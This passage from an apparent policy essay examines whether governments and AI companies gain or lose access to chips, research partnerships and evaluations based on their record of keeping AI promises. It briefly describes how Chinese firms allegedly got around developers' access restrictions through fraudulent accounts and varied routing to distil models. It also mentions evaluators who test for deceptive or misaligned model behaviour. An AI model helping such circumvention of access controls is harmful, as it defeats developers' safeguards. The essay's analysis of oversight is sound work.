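Any of these reasons could have been enough, but the UAE had been improving its export controls for years, whereas the war was new. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the rule as a reward for Emirati support. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects it with Washington's strategy towards Iran and with revenue for American companies. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws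 Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return.

Private interests unrelated to the UAE's record on AI may also have played a part. The Commerce Department said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. None of this proves that the investment bought favourable treatment.

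The approvals that give G42 and Core42 their new access expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two become American companies or successfully reapply. In September 2026, G42 was in early talks about taking on an American majority owner or setting up a new company in the United States, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). An American owner would give American courts and regulators more power over G42, so Washington would have less need to trust it, though the change would not show how well G42 had guarded its chips.

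### Export programmes that consider past conduct

One part of the July 2026 rule makes access depend on a record. Emirati companies can apply for a separate exemption covering some military, space and other sensitive goods, and American officials will consider each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". This is close to what the theory of reputation predicts, except that officials judge companies individually and can also consider American foreign policy.

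The relevant record is also one of guarding technology rather than making AI safe. xAI was on the approved list from the start, although it had published its safety framework months late. A developer can apparently neglect its safety promises without losing access to the Gulf, as long as Washington trusts it to keep chips away from China.

Even a clean record of guarding technology may not protect access to it. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had long held "validated end user" status, which let them send American chipmaking tools to their factories in China without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status, which it called a loophole, though it accused neither company of breaking the rules. It later let them continue the shipments under annual approvals. The companies came from an allied country and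 had apparently complied, but they lost standing access because American policy towards China had changed.

### Who gets to do research together

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It was meant to let government experts compare methods for testing AI. If governments choose research partners by their conduct on AI, that should be easiest to see in this network.

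Which promises a government had signed had little bearing on whether it became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement proposing such cooperation, but neither was a founding member in its own right. Kenya was a founding member without having signed it. China was not a member, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and had an expert on the international panel that carried out the declaration's main promise. The lack of an equivalent institute does not explain China's absence, since Kenya had none at the time either. Rivalry with the United States is a better explanation than any broken promise.

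The United States kept its place in the international network of AI safety institutes after Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing and declined to sign the Paris declaration. Neither decision broke a promise, so the other members had no breach to punish. They also had good reason to keep a partner that was home to most of the leading AI developers. In December 2025, the members renamed the network, dropping the word "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the American institute's name.

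Joint testing can also require participants to trust one another with secrets. The network's first joint exercise did not, because it used Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. The American and British institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so the companies had to trust both institutes to protect confidential information. Neither government had much of a record on AI promises yet, but the two had shared intelligence since the Second World War. Their reputation in security probably helped them cooperate on AI, as Downs and Jones would expect in a new field.

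The US–China science and technology agreement is a partial exception, because China's conduct does seem to have affected the terms. The two governments first signed it in 1979 and usually renewed it every five years. By 2023, American critics were complaining that China restricted access to research data while benefiting from American openness. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the governments revived it that December with new provisions on sharing data, protecting researchers and settling disputes. This fits Downs and Jones's theory, since doubts about China's conduct in science led to stricter terms in the same field.

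American officials said that the new text covered only basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons only a month before, but their agreement did not bring AI back into scientific cooperation. Washington excluded AI because it considered the technology too valuable to share with a rival, whatever that rival's record, and not to punish a broken AI promise.

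No government is publicly known to have gained or lost a place in any of these arrangements because of how well it kept its AI promises. Most of the promises are recent and vague, so a research partner that wanted to judge a government by them would have had little evidence.

### Security partners and military AI

The US-led Political Declaration on military AI is open to any state willing to endorse its principles. It has no procedure for judging whether a member has followed them or for expelling one that has not, so endorsement shows willingness but does not depend on good conduct.

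The closest partnerships on military AI also began before governments made promises about its use. Australia, Britain and the United States included AI in their AUKUS defence partnership when they launched it in September 2021, seventeen months before the Political Declaration. None of them had yet made the promise, so their alliance must explain that choice. The same is true of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which dates from the 1940s and also includes Canada and New Zealand.

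The UAE's defence ties are a better test because they changed recently. CSIS notes that the Emirati air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024, which may have given China information about Western combat aircraft. Two months later, Biden named the UAE a "major defense partner". If Washington had judged the country mainly by its ties to China, the exercise would probably have delayed the decision. American officials may have cared more about Emirati bases and help against Iran, or hoped that closer ties would draw the country away from Beijing.

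Gulf governments also hope that AI can bring them protection. Semafor quotes the analyst Steven Cook calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies", but describes the idea as untested. On this reasoning, Washington would defend a country that hosted valuable American data centres in order to protect them. Because this protection would depend on shared interests, a government with a poor record of keeping promises could get it too.

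The clearest counterexample involves a private supplier, Microsoft. In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. That September, after a review found evidence supporting parts of the report, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

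In this case, part of a government appears to have broken a fairly clear condition and quickly lost access. Staff protests and bad publicity probably also influenced Microsoft, but they depended on the evidence of misuse. The penalty was narrow, since Microsoft continued to provide Israel with cybersecurity services and the United States did not reduce its military cooperation over the episode. Other suppliers could offer similar services, so the unit may have lost less than it seems.

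### The model-copying accusations

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American AI models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the accused as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports the agencies' claim that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since 2024.

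The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The agencies accused the companies of using it to take restricted capabilities from other developers' models. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly sent requests through several routes to get around access restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

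China rejected the accusation the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress in AI to its own technological strength, and the ministry told the US government to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Mao also called for more cooperation on AI. The four accused companies that ABC News contacted did not immediately respond.

American developers had described the activity months earlier. Lawfare reports that in February, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach, so a developer might have trouble identifying a suspicious account without looking for coordination among many accounts.

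### Had anyone broken a promise?

The agencies specifically alleged that the Chinese companies had violated the American developers' terms of use. A company that accepts those terms and then ignores them breaks a promise to the developer, which can close its accounts or sue. But this would be a company's breach of a private contract, and the facts are still disputed.

The Seoul commitments do not forbid the alleged conduct, which is training on a competitor's answers. Two of the six companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had signed the commitments, and both failed to publish the safety frameworks they promised.

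The Chinese government's most relevant promise dates from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. To establish a breach, the US government would have to show that distillation counts as such theft and that the Chinese government supported it, rather than merely knew about it. The distillation accusation could reasonably lower American trust in Chinese AI companies, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the Chinese government keeps its AI promises.

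### What happened next

The advisory was a warning and carried no fine or sanction. The White House had made a similar accusation in April 2026, when its technology adviser Michael Kratsios said the capabilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The response planned at the time, according to the trade magazine Security Management, was to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on better defences. These measures might make copying harder, but they took nothing else away from China, and according to Lawfare they were unlikely to worry Chinese laboratories.

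Less than three weeks after the advisory, Trump and Xi extended their trade truce and agreed on the channel for AI incidents. Wu reports that the two governments also continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods and agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. Wu describes no penalty for copying among the summit's outcomes.

In the same month, the United States publicly accused Chinese companies of cheating in AI and made deals with China on trade, and even on AI. At first sight, this supports Downs and Jones's view that governments judge each other's trustworthiness separately in each field, since a broad loss of trust should have made those deals harder to reach.

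But the deals required little trust. Each government could reimpose tariffs or restrict exports if the other cheated, and a two-month extension limited how much either could lose. The United States also wanted rare earths, which gave China bargaining power regardless of what its AI companies had done. An incident channel can be more useful with a distrusted rival than with a friend, because rivals are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. So the governments might have made the same agreements even if the accusation had widely damaged China's reputation.

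A harder test would be an agreement that made one side vulnerable, such as letting Chinese researchers examine an unreleased American model. If the US government refused, the alleged copying might be the reason, but the refusal might also reflect a wish to protect an American lead, as the exclusion of AI from the science agreement did.

| Case | Promise | Record | Change in standing | Best rival explanation |
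|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's first chips, 2024 | Drop Chinese suppliers and secure the chips | Huawei equipment removed; Chinese stakes moved to a related fund | First advanced chips, at a Microsoft-run site | Washington trusted Microsoft, not G42 |
| Gulf chip deals, 2025 | Invest in the US; meet security and reporting conditions | G42 had a two-year record; Humain had almost none | Up to 35,000 chips for each company | Money and good relations with Washington |
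| UAE's new export category, 2026 | Enforce export controls | Praised by the Commerce Department | Licence-free chips for the government and G42 | Help against Iran, and investment |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, 2025 | Follow the terms of their special status | No violation alleged | Lost standing access; later received annual approvals | Change in American policy towards China |
| Network of AI institutes, from 2024 | Summit declarations on AI safety | No test of past conduct | No known gain or loss of membership over a broken promise | Alliances and technical expertise |
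| US–China science agreement, 2024 | Cooperate and share research | American complaints about access to data | Renewed with stricter terms and without AI | Rivalry over advanced technology |
| UAE defence partnership, 2024 | No specific promise on military AI | Exercise with China's air force | Became a major defence partner | Shared interests against Iran |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance | Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the allegation | Lost some cloud and AI services | Staff protests and bad publicity |
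| Model copying, September 2026 | American developers' terms of use; no clear government promise | Disputed | No penalty at the summit; truce extended and AI channel agreed | Both governments wanted the deals, which needed little trust |

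## What would make reputation count for more in an AI agreement?

No government has publicly lost chips, research partners or military help for breaking an AI promise, partly because hardly anybody can establish that a government has broken one. Negotiators could change this when they write the agreement. In the compliance formula, they can raise p, the chance that others see a breach and believe it happened, or L, what the offender loses in each later period. Duties with deadlines, a monitor with access and an agreed way of judging complaints mostly raise p. Published ratings, and benefits that depend on them, raise L. Rules on excuses and on regaining good standing affect who suffers the loss and for how long.

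### Duties with dates and visible results

Days after the first seven companies accepted the White House commitments in July 2023, Morar and Trivedi argued in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023) that the pledges needed target dates, interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure. The companies' later agreement with the White House had no target dates until December 2026.

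When a commitment to publish something has a deadline, silence after that date is evidence of a breach. Once the Seoul deadline passed, anyone could see that six companies had published no framework. But missing the deadline had no visible effect on their business, so a deadline seems to help others notice a breach without making them care about it.

Some duties are hard to make precise because the science is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. A negotiator can partly avoid this problem by asking for a step that outsiders can observe. For example, a company might promise to publish its results on five named tests within 30 days of releasing a model,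 whether the results are good or bad. Outsiders could check whether the company kept that promise even if experts disagreed about what the results meant.

### A monitor with access

Developers do most of their own testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, and that developers helped to fund some of the outside groups assessing them. The paper counts only what evaluators and funders disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access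 but does not define the term.

It also matters when testers get access to a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testers who see only a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Even a good test may change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

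The study counts a company that quietly fixed a fault as not responding, so the 86% of findings with no response may include some that were fixed. But a quiet fix does nothing for a company's reputation. An agreement could make such fixes visible by requiring a public answer to each serious finding within a fixed time.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

In autumn 2026, two developers gave independent evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements.

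| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
| What the company may remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
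| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The terms at Anthropic come from *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The terms at OpenAI come from *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce), and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the other assessors' terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is less of a public monitor.

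Transluce has the right to publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These rights let readers know when something is missing from a report, so they can decide how much to trust the rest.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public therefore learned of a disagreement that it could not have discovered from Anthropic's report alone.

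When a British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted version of a METR report, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A government regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could have read the full version.

In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce describes its own access in OpenAI's pilot as "not comparable" to that, and Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot does not meet the pledge, though it may satisfy the White House agreement. OpenAI can answer that the work has only begun, since it and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027. In early December, however, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says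 OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from a group called Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

### Who pays the monitor

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Funding creates a similar problem. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as another evaluator, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

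An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes the experiment, which was run with the state's environmental regulator. The regulator required factories to hire their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, it instead assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A frontier AI developer could also pay into a common fund and let someone else choose its auditor, although an AI model's intentions are harder to measure than pollution.

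### The dismissed researchers

Monitors depend on staff to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

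Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the messages that would settle it are confidential. Any company has to protect its secrets, including from well-meaning employees. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they can discourage other staff from talking, which lowers p. An employee who notices that the company has skipped a promised test must now guess whether they may tell an evaluator. The three researchers wrote that they feared open disagreement had already suffered.

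Under Apollo's terms, if a researcher at OpenAI tells Apollo about a skipped test, Apollo must confirm it independently or ask OpenAI to attest to it before publishing. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. An agreement could make reputation count for more by listing in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and by protecting those who speak to one. The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 cover reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, so telling an evaluator such as METR might not be covered.

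### Judging a breach and hearing excuses

Someone also has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach. Foreign investors reacted more strongly to a dispute once a tribunal had ruled against the government. An AI agreement with no tribunal would produce no similar ruling for observers to react to.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows what can happen when an agreement has no impartial body to judge violations. The United States and the Soviet Union created a joint commission to discuss complaints, but it had equal delegations and could not rule against either side. In 1983, American officials found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Soviet territory, where the treaty did not allow it. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, before its foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989.

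Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept an outside judge for their AI incident channel. They could still settle questions that need little judgment, such as whether a shared log shows that a warning arrived within 24 hours of an incident that met a written definition.

Parties sometimes have a good excuse for breaking a promise, and a fair procedure for hearing excuses makes unexcused breaches more informative. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a country report that it expects to miss a target. Russia did so in 1995, months before industrialised countries had to stop producing the main chemicals. The other members asked for regular data, restricted Russia's exports of these substances and supported foreign funding to close the factories. Russia objected to the export limits but stayed in the agreement, and it ended production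 in 2000, after the deadline. Because Russia had reported the problem in advance, nobody had to guess whether it was cheating.

Excuses must carry a penalty, or everyone will use them. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue that a government that can suspend a trade promise by accepting a penalty will do so only when it is under real pressure, and the agreement will survive. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (2008), Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt found that countries whose domestic laws let them use one such escape, extra tariffs on unfairly cheap imports, were more likely to join the World Trade Organization and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs.

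AI developers have been able to get out of their commitments without a penalty. Anthropic removed its promise to pause by publishing a new text, and OpenAI decides for itself when a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. A stricter procedure would require a company to announce a change several months before it took effect, give its evidence to an outside panel, and keep the old promise in the meantime. Customers could then tell whether the company was correcting a badly written rule or escaping an inconvenient one.

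### Ratings as pressure

A rating summarizes a complicated record in a form that busy people can use. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which has graded governments on how they deal with the problem since 2001. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and more likely still if it placed them on a "watch list".

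Countries with the lowest grade can lose some American aid, but the watch list carries no immediate penalty. Some governments on it may have acted because they feared falling further. Some countries entered the report because they had a serious trafficking problem, which might have led to new laws anyway. Kelley and Simmons think public comparison also embarrasses officials and gives campaigners and foreign partners something to cite. They measured whether countries passed laws, and passing a law is easier than catching traffickers.

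In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), they and Rush Doshi later examined the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business. The Bank had no authority over business law, yet governments set up special units to improve their position. India made the ranking a national goal and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

For an AI agreement, a rating would have to measure promise-keeping separately from general caution, which the Future of Life Institute's grades do not do. It would also need to appear regularly, compare everyone on the same questions and come from someone the audience already takes seriously.

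Ratings alone may not be enough for promises that are hard to keep. Steven Hoffman and colleagues, in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), reviewed 224 studies of treaties. They found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective.

### A certificate for countries

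*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for attaching benefits to a rating. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn a certificate by adopting the organisation's minimum safety standards in its own law and showing that it could enforce them. It might license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centres. The scheme would exclude military AI.

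Members would give the certificate its value through trade laws that ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues modelled this partly on aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force. In their proposal, a country must also apply these trade limits to keep its own certificate. A member that kept trading with an offender would risk its own trade access, so enforcement would happen unless the members agreed to stop it.

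Suppose a certified country sells $10 billion of AI products a year, 60% of them to other members, and earns a 25% profit on those sales. Its regulator lets the largest developer skip the required tests, which is worth $5 billion to the country because the developer's models reach the market sooner. The organisation's assessors discover this, give the government six months to correct it, and withdraw the certificate when the government does not.

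The country then loses $1.5 billion a year in profits from members (25% of $6 billion). If going without new chips costs it another $2.5 billion a year, L is $4 billion a year. The table gives the largest gain that the threat of losing the certificate would outweigh for a patient government (δ = 0.9).

| Time needed to win the certificate back | 80% chance of discovery | 20% chance of discovery |
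|---|---|---|
| One year | $2.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Two years | $5.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Five years | $11.8 billion | $2.9 billion |

The government would insist on the tests only if skipping them was likely to be discovered and it expected to lose the certificate for at least two years. Severe trade penalties achieve little if the assessors cannot detect violations. Detection is a weak point of the proposal because each country would mostly inspect its own developers. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement so that foreign inspectors would not learn technical secrets, but it leaves governments judging the companies they most want to succeed.

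A real case like the example occurred in May 2021, when the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards and lowered the country's safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, whatever their own safety records. Mexico changed its aviation law, hired and trained staff, and got its rating back in September 2023.

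That case also shows how a country should be able to regain its reputation. The penalty stopped short of a full ban, the faults were specific, and Mexico knew that correcting them would restore its rating. The assessor can also help a country correct its faults. After a UN audit of Kyrgyzstan's aviation safety in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, according to Trager and colleagues.

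The United States, however, could press Mexico because Mexican airlines needed the American market. If the United States lost an AI certificate, members would have to give up American models and perhaps American chips, and many would probably leave the scheme instead. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, a cascade of others could follow.

### An industry body instead

A less ambitious option is a body to test advanced models before release, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing, according to a CNN report relayed in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed an American-led version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

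An industry body could start sooner than an international organisation, and it would judge companies directly. But FINRA's power comes from a law that requires most brokers to belong. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises its work. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep selling its models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would at least require embedded evaluators.

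Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

### Would anyone sign?

All of these measures make a promise more demanding, and governments can decline to make it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measure an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done, and attribute most compliance to treaties that require little change. States gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger penalties, and states that doubt they can comply will stay out. If 30 countries promise to publish an annual AI strategy and all of them do, while eight promise to stop unsafe training runs and six of them do, the second agreement prevents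 more harm despite its lower compliance rate.

The record on AI so far fits this argument. At A Coruña, fewer than half of the attending countries endorsed the more detailed declaration on military AI.

Research on environmental treaties suggests that the trade-off depends on which part of the agreement is demanding. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 of these treaties in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013). Precise obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not, and offers of assistance increased it. Environmental treaties rarely threaten anything as severe as a ban on chips, so the result for enforcement may not carry over to AI. The result for assistance is more promising, because many countries want chips, models and help with testing.

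Negotiators can also begin with a few willing countries. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a small group can set demanding rules and admit others once they are ready to accept them. Such a group often achieves deeper cooperation, they argued, than one that admits everyone at the start. For AI, this works only if the group includes enough of the world's chips, customers or developers to make joining worthwhile. A group without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers.

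A different danger with ratings is that powerful governments will distort them. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's trafficking experts on 14 of 17 disputed ratings. The World Bank abandoned its business ranking in 2021, after investigators found that staff had altered data under pressure. One change kept China in 78th place when it should have fallen to 85th.

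Publishing the data and the scoring rules would let outsiders recalculate a grade and notice such changes. Trager and colleagues would also divide seats on the board among countries with frontier developers, countries without them, and independent experts. China would still have reason to distrust a rating from an American-led body, and American officials would distrust one that Beijing could influence. Two raters who used the same published questions might persuade more people than a single rater, at least where they agreed.

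The last difficulty is that a promisor nobody trusts has little reputation left to lose. A certificate can restore its incentive to comply because certification depends on present conduct. The country in the example would gain $4 billion a year by correcting its faults, even if nobody trusted it. Returning benefits in stages, with model sales after one successful inspection and chips after a second, would give it something to lose at each step.

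Tying benefits to a good compliance record works only on governments that want the benefits and believe they can earn them. North Korea has been on the Financial Action Task Force's harshest list for well over a decade, and the prospect of removal has not changed its policy. It faces so many other sanctions that removal would bring it little. A government that expected the United States to deny it chips no matter what it did on safety would also have little reason to seek a certificate.
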